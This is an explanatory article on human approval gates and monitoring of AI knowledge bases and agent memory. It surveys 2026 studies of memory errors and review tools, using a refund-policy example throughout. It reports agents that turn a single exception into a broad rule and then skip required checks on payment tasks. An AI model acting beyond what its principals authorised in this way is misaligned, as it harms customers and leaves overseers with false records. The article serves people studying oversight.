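# Human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop oversight of AI knowledge bases and agent memory

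## The two kinds of oversight and the knowledge they apply to

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model carries out a task in steps, calling tools and reading what they return. Many agents now save notes in one session and read them in later ones. Some organisations also let a model write and maintain the reference articles that their staff and other AI systems consult. In both cases the system depends on text it wrote, and an error in that text can cause errors in much of the later work. People can guard against this with human-in-the-loop oversight, in which a person approves each change before it takes effect, or human-on-the-loop oversight, in which changes take effect at once while a person watches, corrects and reverses them.

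Suppose a shop that gives refunds for 30 days after purchase uses an agent for customer support. The agent can issue those refunds itself and passes any other request to a manager. One customer asks on day 60, and the manager grants the refund as an exception. The agent closes the case and stores the note "the refund window is 60 days" for future sessions. The manager did nothing wrong, but the note is false because it turns one exception into a rule. It would have been true if it had recorded only that this customer got a refund on day 60.

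### Whether the change waits for a person

A write is any operation that adds, edits, merges or deletes stored knowledge. A human is in the loop if the write waits for a person's decision. In that case, the refund note sits in a queue, and the agent keeps applying the 30-day rule until someone decides. A human is on the loop if the write goes live without waiting, but a person monitors the store and can correct or reverse what is in it. The note is then readable within seconds, and a supervisor might find it in the change log that evening and delete it. The human is out of the loop if nobody monitors the store or nobody can change it.

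Baum and Laux's *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) gives this test a causal form. They define the default chain of events as what happens when nobody outside the process steps in. A person is on the loop when the default chain produces an output without them, but they could have prevented, changed or overridden it. A person is in the loop when the output needs their endorsement to take effect. A practical way to apply the test is to consider whether the store would still gain entries if the reviewer were away for a week. It would under human-on-the-loop oversight but not under human-in-the-loop oversight.

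The test settles some cases that are intuitively unclear. A reviewer who clicks "approve" on everything is still in the loop, since Baum and Laux count a mandatory sign-off as a gate "however routine" it is. If a system publishes each entry after 24 hours unless somebody objects, the human is on the loop, because publication doesn't require approval even though there is time to object first. The test applies to one process at a time. If one person at a company approves writes and another audits the approvals, the auditor is on the loop over a process that already has a human in the loop.

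Some writers reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) follows Baum and Laux in treating oversight, in the normative sense, as a mode of human-on-the-loop, because an approver is part of the process that produces the output. Common usage covers both roles. The stricter usage has merit, though, because someone who approves every entry helps make the store, and their mistakes need catching too.

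### Where the terms come from

The "loop" is the feedback loop of control engineering, in which a controller senses, acts and senses again. Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at MIT, studied what he called supervisory control, where a computer runs that loop by itself while a person programs it from time to time and receives information from it. Much of the early work concerned undersea vehicles with mechanical arms. An operator using one system under development at MIT in the late 1970s could store a program for taking a nut off a bolt, start it with a button, and take back control by pulling the control stick.

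In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing the whole job to a computer that decides whether to do the job and whether to tell anyone. Human-in-the-loop oversight ends at level 5, where the computer chooses an action and carries it out if the person approves. Human-on-the-loop oversight begins at level 6, where the computer informs the person in time to stop it. At level 7 the computer acts and then always reports what it did, and at level 8 it reports only when someone asks. For stored knowledge, level 7 corresponds to an alert about every write, and level 8 to a change log that someone has to remember to open.

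The phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop" became familiar through the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, sorted robotic weapons into three groups. Human-in-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force only on a human command. Human-on-the-loop weapons select targets and deliver force under the oversight of an operator who can override them, and human-out-of-the-loop weapons need no human input. The US Air Force had already predicted that people would increasingly move from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

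Human Rights Watch argues that if supervision is limited enough, a weapon with a human on the loop is in effect out of the loop, a point that applies well to software. Its report quotes the military analyst Peter W. Singer on an American gun system that shoots down incoming rockets, whose operator has about half a second to override it. Human-in-the-loop approval can be just as limited: Israel's Iron Dome needs an operator's command to fire, but the operator has to give it almost instantly. The test of whether a change waits for a person therefore shows whether a person's decision is necessary, but not whether that person has the time and information to decide well. Reviewers of stored knowledge usually have more time, and can spend an hour on a doubtful entry, though this delays the change.

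The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is vaguer than the requirement for human control of weapons that accounts of American policy often describe, and the directive never uses the word "loop". The department's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) already contained the phrase about human judgment. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the department had kept the phrase through the revision and that it had been central to the US position at the United Nations.

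The Directive's categories match the loop terms only roughly. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, which is close to human-in-the-loop, but the category includes "fire and forget" missiles that need no human input after launch. Human Rights Watch (2013) matched its human-on-the-loop category to what the Directive then called human-supervised autonomous weapons. The department classes these as autonomous weapons even though operators can override them. The current definition also requires that operators be able to stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a supervisor can delete a bad entry only after it has caused a month of wrong refunds, the override comes too late to meet such a requirement.

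The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI offered another set of definitions in its 2019 ethics guidelines. The group defined human-in-the-loop as the capability for human intervention in every decision cycle, and noted that this is often neither possible nor desirable. It defined human-on-the-loop as the capability to intervene during the design cycle and to monitor the system in operation. It added "human-in-command", the ability to oversee the system's overall activity and to decide when and how to use it. For an agent, this would include deciding whether it should keep a memory at all. These definitions are looser than the causal ones. A pause button available at every decision would seem to satisfy the group's first definition, even if the system can proceed without waiting for a person.

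Machine-learning researchers use "human-in-the-loop" in another sense. *A Survey of Human-in-the-loop for Machine Learning* (2021) organises its subject by data preparation, labelling, and model training and inference. *VILOD* (2025), which presents an image-labelling tool, describes the usual workflow: a model proposes labels, people correct them, and the model trains on the corrections. The two senses are easy to mix up because both involve a person correcting a machine. If a support lead marks the agent's 60-day answer as wrong and the correction goes into a training set, the next version of the model may behave differently, but the stored sentence does not change.

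*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that a single person, the user of an AI agent, now fills the human roles from all these histories. The user is expected to prevent unintended harm, as in aviation, and to authorise consequential actions, as with weapons, and the same clicks may also serve as training data.

### Knowledge bases and agent memory

A knowledge base is a shared, organised collection of facts or articles that people or AI systems consult, such as a company's help centre, an encyclopedia or a database of protein functions. Agent memory consists of the notes, facts and procedures that an agent saves in one session and reads in later ones. The boundary is loose, since several agents can share a memory and an agent can edit a help centre. Both are stored knowledge, which means they are kept outside the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). A person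 can therefore correct an entry without retraining the model, which is a large part of why human oversight of stored knowledge is feasible.

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, sorts agent memory into four kinds. Working memory is whatever is currently in the model's context. Episodic memory records particular events, semantic memory holds general facts drawn from them, and procedural memory holds reusable skills, such as a script for processing a return. The refund error happened when the shop's agent turned an episodic memory into a semantic one. Du gives the example of a support agent that handles hundreds of similar returns and condenses them into a rule about replacing damaged goods, whereas the shop's agent generalized from a single case. Du calls this kind of generalization fragile and hard to validate even when the evidence is plentiful.

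The storage can be plain text in the prompt, a database table, a library of code, or an index that finds entries by similarity of meaning. Who decides what goes in matters more for oversight. Du distinguishes fixed rules written by developers, a model that chooses when to call memory tools, and a model trained to manage its memory. In all three, code or a model decides on each entry, and there is no human reviewer unless the organisation adds one.

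Switching memory off would avoid the problem, but agents would complete fewer tasks that depend on earlier sessions. Du reports that in MemoryArena, a benchmark of interdependent tasks spread across sessions, task completion fell from over 80% to roughly 45% when an agent with active memory was replaced by one with only a long context.

### The write-and-read cycle

Du describes an agent with memory in two equations. One gives the action, the other the memory that the agent will have at the next step:

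$$a_t = \pi_\theta(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t),\ g_t)$$

$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t)$$

Here $t$ counts steps. The input $x_t$ is what arrives at that step, such as a customer's message, and $a_t$ is the action the agent takes. $M_t$ is the whole memory at that step. The read operation $R$ picks out the part of the memory that seems relevant to the input, and $g_t$ stands for the agent's current goals. The policy $\pi_\theta$, usually a language model with weights $\theta$, turns the input, the retrieved memory and the goals into an action. In the second equation, $o_t$ is feedback from the environment, $r_t$ is any reward-like signal, such as a customer's rating, and $U$ is the operation that writes to the memory and manages it. $U$ appends to the memory and, in a well-designed system, also summarises, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and deletes.

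In the refund case, $x_t$ is the request on day 60. The read returns the 30-day rule, so the action $a_t$ is to ask the manager, and $o_t$ is the manager's approval. $U$ then produces an $M_{t+1}$ that contains the false sentence "the refund window is 60 days". Some weeks later, another customer asks on day 45. The read returns that sentence, and the policy issues the refund. The weights $\theta$ have not changed, so any test of the model before deployment used the same $\pi_\theta$ with a different $M$.

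Human-in-the-loop oversight requires a person to approve the output of $U$ before it enters the memory that $R$ reads. The system can save the proposed entry as a pending change, but ordinary reads don't return it, and the agent keeps working from the old memory until a person decides. With human-on-the-loop oversight, the output of $U$ becomes the new memory immediately, and the person corrects it with a later write. Any action the agent takes before that correction can draw on the uncorrected version.

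### Why overseeing a write differs from overseeing an action

The refund case already had a human in the loop. The manager rightly approved the refund, but nobody approved the entry the agent then wrote. A company can require sign-off on every exceptional refund and still have no one checking what its agent concludes from them. Worse, the false entry weakens the existing check. Requests between day 31 and day 60 used to go to the manager as exceptions, but once the agent treats them as ordinary, the manager stops seeing them.

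Someone approving an action can see most of what they need to judge, such as the customer, the purchase and the amount, while someone approving a write has to judge a general statement against cases that have not arrived yet. A customer who asks on day 10 gets a refund under either rule, and one who asks on day 90 is over the limit under both. The 60-day sentence may therefore sit in the store for weeks without affecting any outcome, and then change the outcome of every request that falls between the two limits.

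Its effects also feed back into the memory. Du warns that "one bad write can pollute the store for many steps", because what the agent does determines what it writes next. After the refund on day 45, the agent may record another successful refund past day 30, which would seem to confirm the false rule. The feedback signals are unlikely to reveal the error, since customers seldom complain about refunds they were not owed. A later summary of refund practice might then state the 60-day window as established policy, supported by several cases.

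Deleting a sentence that an agent has saved is often easy and stops the agent from reading it, but it doesn't recover money already paid out, correct what customers were told about a 60-day window, or remove the summary that repeats it. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) observes that when an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. A message that a new memory has been saved leaves the person some control, provided someone reads it in time, because the entry is live but can be deleted without consequence until an affected customer writes in.

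That grace period is shorter when affected requests come in more often. If two customers a day ask for refunds between day 31 and day 60, and the agent pays them all, a supervisor who finds the entry after a week will have about 14 wrong refunds to deal with. At a shop that gets one such request a month, the same supervisor would probably find the entry before it did any harm.

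## How AI systems write and revise stored knowledge, and where errors enter

The false note in the refund case arose when the agent turned a conversation into a sentence, but errors can also enter at every later step. The system compares the new entry with what it already holds, saves it, may merge it with similar entries or rewrite it during consolidation, retrieves it when it seems relevant, and eventually deletes or replaces it. In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) tested memory systems on long simulated conversations, using a list of the entries each system should hold after each session. They found that errors built up as the systems extracted and updated entries, then carried through to the answers.

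### Extraction, comparison and saving

In extraction, a model reads a conversation and writes down what seems worth keeping. One typical error is inventing a fact. In an example from Chen and colleagues, an assistant wrongly recalls that a user's friends are Linda and Mark. The user's reply names Linda and Joseph, but the system stores Mark. A reviewer who searched the transcript for "Mark" would find the name in the assistant's mistaken sentence.

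The refund note is a case of overgeneralisation, which Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Trap*, define precisely. Let $H$ be the interaction and $m$ the note the agent writes about it. Let $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ be the set of situations in which the lesson from the interaction is warranted, and $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ the set that the note covers. The note is too broad if it covers any situation that the interaction does not warrant:

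$$\mathrm{sc}(m)\setminus\mathrm{sc}(H)\neq\emptyset$$

In the refund case, $\mathrm{sc}(H)$ contains one customer's purchase, while $\mathrm{sc}(m)$ contains every request up to day 60. The difference includes every request from day 31 onwards that no manager has seen.

Liang and colleagues measured how often agents record a user's instruction more broadly than the user gave it. Five Claude models carried out small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file. When the agent asked for confirmation, a scripted user told it to stop asking, and the agent then wrote a note for future sessions. Of 599 notes, 93% were broader than the user's instruction, by about two levels on a five-level scale. The researchers then gave the notes to agents doing simulated high-stakes tasks, such as changing a payment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acted without the necessary check in 66 to 81% of episodes, and Claude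 Opus 4.7 in 35 to 58%. Without memory, both did so in under 1%. The researchers chose tasks where the notes did not apply, so these rates show how harmful a misapplied note can be, but not how often notes would be misapplied in ordinary work.

*MemEvoBench* (2026), a set of tests for harmful changes in agent memory, includes refund cases much like the shop's. In one, an agent turns past small refunds into a rule to approve minor claims without investigation. In another, an agent turns a forum's claim about dishonest customers into a rule to automatically decline certain requests from accounts with a return rate above 15%. A shop would probably notice the second rule sooner, because customers complain when they are wrongly refused.

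Next, the system looks for existing entries on the same subject. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang et al., 2026) describes this comparison with keys and values. The key is what an entry is about, such as the refund window, and the value is what it claims, such as 30 days. Two entries conflict if they have the same key and incompatible values. Recognising that the keys match is the difficult part. If the agent had written "the manager accepts returns two months after purchase", a system might file the note under a different key and keep both entries without detecting a conflict. According to *StaleBench* (2026), a benchmark of outdated retrieval, agent memory systems detect matching facts with weaker methods than those database researchers developed decades ago, which lowers the rate at which they return current facts by tens of percentage points.

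Finding the match can also do harm, because many systems keep the newest value when two conflict. That is the right policy when a fact has changed, but here it would replace the true 30-day rule with the false 60-day one.

If the system then saves the entry without a link to the conversation, a later reader cannot tell that the rule is based on a single exception. Outsiders can also plant false entries.

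### Merging and consolidation

Merging combines entries that seem to cover the same topic. Suppose the shop's knowledge base has one entry giving customers 60 days to report a manufacturing fault and another giving them 30 days to return something they don't want. If the system merged these into an entry giving customers 60 days to return an item, the new entry would be false even though both originals were true.

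Models make this error more often when they have to merge on a schedule. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, gave a model a stream of puzzles of six types. When it had to consolidate after every eight examples, it routinely combined examples of different types into one lesson. When it could keep the raw examples indefinitely, it eventually assembled a clean collection covering all six types, though this took 71 steps.

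Consolidation rewrites many entries into fewer, either during ordinary work or as a separate pass, such as Anthropic's "dreaming" feature. Its typical error is losing a condition. Du calls the cumulative effect summarisation drift: each pass drops some rare details, until the agent has a generic version of its history that fails on unusual cases. In Du's example, an instruction never to call the production database directly might remain after one summary but be gone by the third. In the refund case, even with a perfect check at extraction, the agent could have correctly written "a manager may approve refunds up to day 60" and a later pass could have shortened this to "refunds up to day 60".

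Zhang and colleagues also compared one shared store, consolidated across 15 science tasks in sequence, with separate stores built from one task each. A language model labelled the entries. The shared store accumulated overgeneralised entries at about five times the rate of the separate stores, and useless entries at about 20 times.

### Retrieval and deletion

An agent can misuse a correctly worded entry. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving agents the raw transcript of the coding chore instead of a note. A transcript cannot overstate what the user said, but Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 still acted unsafely in 10 to 60% of episodes. Notes usually led to unsafe actions more often, by a factor of 1.1 to 4.3. The breadth of a note did not consistently predict how often it led to unsafe actions, and the researchers concluded that auditing the text of notes is not enough.

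Old entries can also influence an agent that has the updated ones. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), which tests whether memory makes agents too deferential to users, describes agents that recognise an updated preference but still let the old one influence their answers. Sorting entries by date only partly helps, since the model may still receive the outdated entry, ranked second. *StaleBench* compared two set-ups that both ranked the same entry first for each query. When the model couldn't see the entries' dates, accuracy still differed by 29.5 points in one comparison and 65.6 in another.

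A system may fail to retire an outdated entry, or it may delete a true one, as when a clean-up pass finds both refund windows and removes the 30-day rule as superseded. *MoM* (2026) tested the second kind of error by replacing a correct value with a wrong one and later telling the system that the new value was wrong, without repeating the old one. A system that kept old values restored the correct one in every case where it had made the wrong update, but in none when that feature was switched off.

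Yet deletion is also one of the more useful operations. In one of the memory stores that Zhang and colleagues examined, from a simulated shopping site, a single stored procedure made the agent more likely to click "Next" repeatedly instead of "Buy Now". Removing that entry raised the agent's success rate.

### What repeated rewriting does to a store

Zhang and colleagues tested whether agents' memory keeps improving as they add experiences to it and rewrite it. The tasks were simulated household chores, school-science experiments, online shopping, everyday apps, and a stream of grid puzzles the researchers based on the ARC-AGI reasoning test. The models ranged from small ones such as GPT-5-nano to GPT-5.4, and their weights stayed fixed. In many of the tests, the researchers supplied records of correct solutions, so flaws in the resulting memory could not be explained by flawed experiences.

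Performance typically rose and then fell. On the shopping site, one method's success rate was 0.64 with a memory distilled from 8 examples and 0.20 with one distilled from 128, the same as with no memory. In another test, GPT-5.4 started with 19 puzzles that it had solved without memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions, updating the memory after each puzzle, and after ten rounds it solved only 10 of the 19. That comparison exaggerates the loss somewhat, because the researchers chose only puzzles the model had already solved, and a model doesn't solve the same puzzles on every attempt. Over ten repeats, accuracy was 70.0% with a memory built in one pass and 55.8% with one built puzzle by puzzle, and this 14-point gap is a better estimate of the harm from piecemeal updating.

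To find out which part of the updating causes the harm, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same puzzles in the same order and changed only what each update could do. The scores below are the percentage of test puzzles the model solved after 400 compulsory updates, one for each training puzzle. They measure how useful the memory was for solving puzzles and do not directly measure how many entries were true.

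| What an update could do | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Add, delete and rewrite entries in place | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old store visible | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not edit them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old store hidden | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw records, with no consolidation | 76.6% |

Without memory, the model solved 38.6% of problems. Correct solutions stored in raw form raised that by 38 points, but after 400 rounds of rewriting they provided little benefit.

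The first and third rows give the cleanest test of rewriting because they differ only in whether the model can edit existing entries. Forbidding edits gained 20.8 points. The append-only version in the second row gained much less, probably because it also forbids deletion, so bad entries stay in the store and the model sees them whenever it writes a new one. If the old store is hidden from the model, the update $U$ in Du's equation for memory updates no longer depends on the existing memory $M_t$, so an early mistake cannot shape later entries. Hiding the store gained another 20 points over the visible append-only version. The remaining 6.6-point gap between the hidden store and the raw records comes from what the model loses when it first summarises a puzzle.

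Zhang and colleagues call in-place rewriting the most damaging single step. The figures support the claim of harm, but seeing old entries has about as large an effect. The small differences are also uncertain. The score of 43.2 had a standard deviation of 6.8 over ten runs, so the 6.8-point gain from the visible append-only store could be noise. Hiding the store is not a practical fix, because the model cannot remove duplicates it cannot see. With eight puzzles per update, the hidden store grew to nearly five times as many entries as the visible one and exceeded the model's context. Waiting for more evidence before each update worked better. With 32 puzzles per update and rewriting allowed, accuracy after 400 steps was 59.0%.

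The same pattern appeared in stronger models, at least up to GPT-5.5. The researchers gave four models full control over their own memory, including the ability to inspect and delete entries. GPT-5.5 rose from 78% without memory to a peak of 80%, then fell to 68% by step 400. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its score without memory. DeepSeek V4 Pro rose from 28% to 40% and ended at 18%. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered the scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 by less than four points, so long prompts don't explain the decline.

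### Errors that return after deletion

Deleting a false rule may not get rid of it, because the agent's records still contain what it did while following the rule. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this error reproduction. If a supervisor deletes the 60-day sentence after the agent has paid three late refunds, the agent can infer the same rule from those payment records at the next consolidation and store it as a new entry with no link to the deleted one.

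Wang and colleagues compared ways of storing experience, using three open-weight models on three benchmarks of household, shopping and science tasks. Each agent went through ten rounds of work and memory updates, and the researchers tested it on tasks it had not seen. A basic agent without memory across tasks succeeded on 40.6% of tasks, averaged over the nine combinations of model and benchmark. Agents that stored raw records averaged 53.5%, agents that stored inferred rules 49.0%, and agents that stored both 49.3%. Adding rules to the records lowered the average success rate, though it helped in two of the nine combinations. The researchers' own design averaged 59.9%. It kept the records, wrote fresh guidance for each task where that seemed useful, and discarded the guidance afterwards.

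These results are consistent with the idea that stored rules perpetuate errors, but they don't prove it, since rules might perform worse because they leave out useful detail. Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence. The rules that agents wrote later were associated with earlier rules, which they describe as consistent with error reproduction. Their design doesn't fully prevent errors from being reproduced, because the discarded guidance still influences the actions that go into the records.

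A similar problem affects derived entries, such as summaries or rules, which a system produces from other entries. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) found that when somebody corrected a fact but left a conclusion the system had drawn from it, accuracy on later questions was 90.7%. Removing the outdated conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the conclusion's content caused the damage, not the extra text. Correcting the source alone fell further behind the longer the error had stood, because the system had drawn more conclusions from it.

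### Facts that change

Entries can become false without anyone making a mistake. If a shop extends its refund window from 30 to 45 days, the stored 30-day rule is out of date.

Zhou and colleagues tested how much harm this can do. In their main experiment, a simulated agent had to choose the tool that a hidden setting accepted. An append-only memory, which kept every past observation in use, worked well while the setting was stable. When the setting reversed, its success rate fell to 0.210, compared with 0.309 for an agent with no memory. A memory that withdrew entries once new evidence contradicted them reached 0.950. The paper gives a condition for when outdated memory is worse than none:

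$$\xi\eta > b$$

Here $\xi$ is the probability that the system retrieves the outdated value, $\eta$ is the probability that the agent then follows it, and $b$ is the benefit of the memory entries that are still current. If a system returns the old refund window in 60% of cases and the agent follows it in 80% of those, the outdated entry causes errors in 48% of cases. Leaving memory on makes sense only if the benefit of the current entries outweighs those errors.

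The agent in this experiment was a deterministic program with no language model, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how often a real agent would be caught by it. Zhou and colleagues did use a language model on a separate benchmark of updated facts. It answered 58.3% of the questions correctly with append-only memory, and 89.0% with either the withdrawal method or a simple policy of using the newest value, so the simple policy may be enough for clean updates.

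A memory that treats the latest statement as current fails when an old statement reappears. Suppose a shop's return window is now 45 days and the agent reads an old help page that says 30. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) tested 130 such cases, and this kind of memory gave the outdated answer in 88.5% of them. A guard that stopped retired values from being restored merely because they had reappeared cut this to 0.8%. However, if the shop did go back to 30 days, the same guard would reject the true update. The two situations can look identical in the text, so the system needs a record of where the statement came from, or confirmation from someone who knows what the shop decided.

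The widely used memory system Mem0 also has trouble with changed facts. In tests reported in *MoM*, it gave outdated answers to 44–59% of questions about them and did worst with the longest history. Storing the raw facts with tags showing their order reduced the rate of outdated answers to about 6%.

### Human-written and model-written instructions

Several experiments from 2026 compare procedural knowledge written by people with knowledge written by models. Much of this work concerns skills, which are folders of instructions and scripts that an agent can load when a task needs them. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of model and agent software on 87 tasks. Human-curated skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. On three of the combinations, agents also wrote their own skills before a fresh session attempted the task. These self-written skills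 lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with no skills, while human-curated skills raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points.

Bad content explains only part of this deficit. In an audit of 12 runs by two of the agents, 10 never opened the skills that the model had written. But when agents did use them, errors could be severe. One generated skill stated that a 3D scan was in millimetres and included a script with the corresponding conversion. The agent ran the script without question and calculated a mass that was wrong by a factor of a thousand. The human-curated skill for the same task warned against assuming millimetres. (The benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept the millimetre reading as well, so even a seemingly clear false entry can be open to dispute.)

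The gain from human-curated skills is probably somewhat smaller than the headline figure. Li and colleagues rejected candidate tasks on which skills made no measurable difference, which skews the results in their favour. Zhang and Long (2026), in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, reanalysed the public runs and found that some of the gain came from quirks in the grading. Excluding those cases reduced the gain from 17.6 to 15.3 points. They still found significant gains on 30 of 83 tasks and no significant losses.

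Other comparisons found smaller differences. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) studied the instruction files that software projects provide for coding agents. On 138 tasks from 12 projects, developer-written files raised success rates by an average of 2.4 points, while model-written files lowered them by 2. Neither effect was statistically significant, but the difference between the two was (p = 0.038). Model-written files also raised costs by more than 20%. *Do LLM-Generated Skills Make Better AI Data Scientists?* (2026) found no significant benefit from model-written skills across 56 data-science tasks and nine model configurations.

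The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), in which a model tested and revised its skills. On 83 *SkillsBench* tasks, GPT-6 Luna's pass rate was 45.5% without skills, 42.9% with skills that the model wrote but never tested, and 56.4% with human-curated skills. The rate rose to 60.7% with skills that a model had revised using test results and a separate reviewing model had accepted, though these didn't beat the human-curated skills in every domain. Model authorship therefore isn't the main problem, since model-written skills lowered the overall pass rate only when they were untested.

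Testing of this kind needs an automatic check for success, which coding tasks often have but the refund note lacks. None of these experiments had a person correct a model's draft, so they don't show how much human review would improve model-written knowledge.

### Where memory helps

Memory also produced large gains in the same studies. On simulated household chores, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini succeeded on about 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with the raw records of earlier attempts. Du reports that Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, reached technology milestones 15.3 times more slowly without its library of skills, which it stores as code after verifying that they work. Memory thus helped most in these studies when it kept the original records or when its entries had been tested. But if an agent keeps every record, the collection eventually grows too large for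 it to read in full. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents will need some form of consolidation in the long run.

### Which errors a single write can reveal

A reviewer can catch some of these errors by checking a single write against the right material. The 60-day sentence is plainly wrong when read alongside the conversation in which the manager made an exception. A reviewer can spot a bad merge by seeing both original entries, and a lost condition by seeing the previous version. Without the previous version, the shorter sentence may look like an improvement.

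Other errors aren't visible in any single write. When the shop changes its refund window, the old entry becomes false even though nobody has edited it, so there is no write for an approval gate to review. An agent can also relearn a removed false rule from several old cases that the rule itself produced. The cases are real and seem to support the rule, so a reviewer who doesn't know where they came from has good reason to approve it. When an agent applies a correctly worded note too broadly, a reviewer can catch the error only by watching what the agent does.

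Zhang and colleagues detected gradual decline by giving the model the same test puzzles after 100, 200 and 400 updates. A shop could run a similar check by asking its agent the same 20 refund questions every week, including one about a customer who asks for a refund on day 45.

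## Approval before a change takes effect

At an approval gate, the agent proposes a write, and software produces a diff showing what would change. The write then waits until a person approves it, rejects it, edits the wording or merges it with an existing entry. Some language editions of Wikipedia work similarly, showing readers the last approved version of an article while newer edits wait. Whether the gate stops the refund note depends largely on what the person can see when deciding.

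### What happens to a single proposed write

Augment Code's *How we built Memory Review* (2025) describes a simple gate for a coding assistant. The assistant used to save memories automatically, and users could check them only by opening the raw memory file. Now a notice such as "1 Pending Memory" appears in the chat, where the user can approve, edit or discard the proposed memory. The user was just in the conversation and knows what they meant. Approval is harder for the shop, because a customer shouldn't decide its refund policy and the support lead who could judge the note wasn't in the conversation. The gate therefore has to show the support lead the relevant information.

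*memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) specifies an open-source message format, also called memorywire, that gives agents the same memory operations and approval step across five storage systems. The `remember` operation adds an entry, `recall` reads entries, `forget` deletes them, `merge` collapses duplicates, and `expire` removes entries under a rule, such as a maximum age. A developer can require approval for `remember`, `forget` and `merge`, while `recall` and `expire` run without it.

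The approval gate in memorywire is off by default. Once a developer connects a review service, memorywire holds any request that has an approval flag or matches a policy rule. A policy rule is safer than a flag the agent sets itself, because such a flag lets the agent decide which of its own writes a person sees.

The reviewer receives the type of operation, the agent's identifier, the original request and a diff against the current store, sometimes with a line of reasoning. The response records whether the reviewer approved, who they were, when they decided and, optionally, why.

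Until a reviewer decides, memorywire keeps a proposed entry in the same table as the live ones but sets its deletion-time column to −1. Ordinary reads return only rows where that column is empty, so they skip both pending and deleted entries. Approval empties the column and makes the entry live. Rejection deletes the row, either permanently or with a recoverable copy. The reviewer can also merge the proposal into an existing entry or delete an older entry that it replaces. All of memorywire's own reads apply this filter, but a separate reporting tool that queries the table directly will also return pending entries unless its developer adds the same filter.

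An optional feature tracks which kinds of write a reviewer always approves or rejects, and approves matching writes automatically after a set number of consistent decisions. It logs every automatic decision, but those writes no longer wait for a person, so the human is at best on the loop for them. A run of approvals is also limited evidence that a kind of note is reliable. If 5% of such notes are false, a reviewer who catches every false one still has a 36% chance ($0.95^{20}$) of seeing 20 true notes in a row. A reviewer who approves by habit would produce a consistent record sooner, so the feature would end review where it was already least effective.

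Munirathinam's evaluation tests the software's search accuracy and speed on 100 facts, its resistance to a compromised storage system, its recovery after an attacker has planted entries, and its compatibility with the five storage systems. All five passed a check on pending entries. The evaluation doesn't measure how often people approve false entries. Munirathinam plans a study with 10 to 20 operators, but its main measure is whether the workflow takes less time than approving everything blindly, which wouldn't show how often operators approve false entries either.

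### The refund note as a reviewer would see it

The least informative diff of the refund note contains only an addition:

```
+ The refund window is 60 days.
```

The reviewer gets this version if the system fails to recognise that the store already has an entry on the subject. The sentence is clear and plausible, and nothing on the screen contradicts it. If the system does find the existing rule, the diff is more useful:

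```
- The refund window is 30 days.
+ The refund window is 60 days.
```

A support lead who had heard nothing about a new policy would probably stop here and check. But shops do change their refund windows, and the diff would look exactly the same if this one had. The source conversation resolves the doubt:

```
- The refund window is 30 days.
+ The refund window is 60 days.

Source: support case, refund requested on day 60
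Manager's decision: approved for this customer as an exception
```

The error is now obvious, so the reviewer can reject the note or edit it to say that a manager approved one refund on day 60 as an exception.

memorywire doesn't guarantee this third view. A proposed entry can name its source, and a review request can include the agent's reasoning, but both fields are optional and neither has to contain the conversation. The reasoning is a poor substitute in any case, because it may come from the model that made the mistake. If the agent explained that "the manager confirmed refunds at 60 days", the reviewer would have a misleading reason for approving a false entry.

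Entries can also sound more certain than the conversations they came from. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two personal agents stored after receiving a history of conversations. When the agents stored a proposal that the user had never acknowledged, they recorded it as confirmed information or a fact about the user 86–100% of the time. They also sometimes dropped the conditions attached to a proposal they stored. A reviewer who reads only the entry can't tell whether the user agreed to a proposal or ignored it.

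TOW's *Memory diffs*, the documentation for a workspace tool with a similar review screen, warns reviewers that generated wording "may overstate certainty or miss context". It tells them to reject proposals that are speculative, unsupported or misleadingly broad, and to read the source before approving anything that affects customers or finances, as a refund rule does.

### Reviewing a whole batch: Anthropic's dreaming feature

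Anthropic's Managed Agents service gives agents memory stores, collections of text files that persist between sessions. Its dreaming feature, still a research preview, consolidates a store in a separate job. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the job reads one existing store and transcripts of 1 to 100 past sessions. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds new insights. It usually takes a few minutes to a few hours.

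The job copies the existing store and writes only to the copy. The developer can then discard the new store or attach it to future sessions, and can correct individual entries before attaching it. Rerunning the job with an instruction to fix a specific line is unlikely to work, because the instructions guide the consolidation as a whole.

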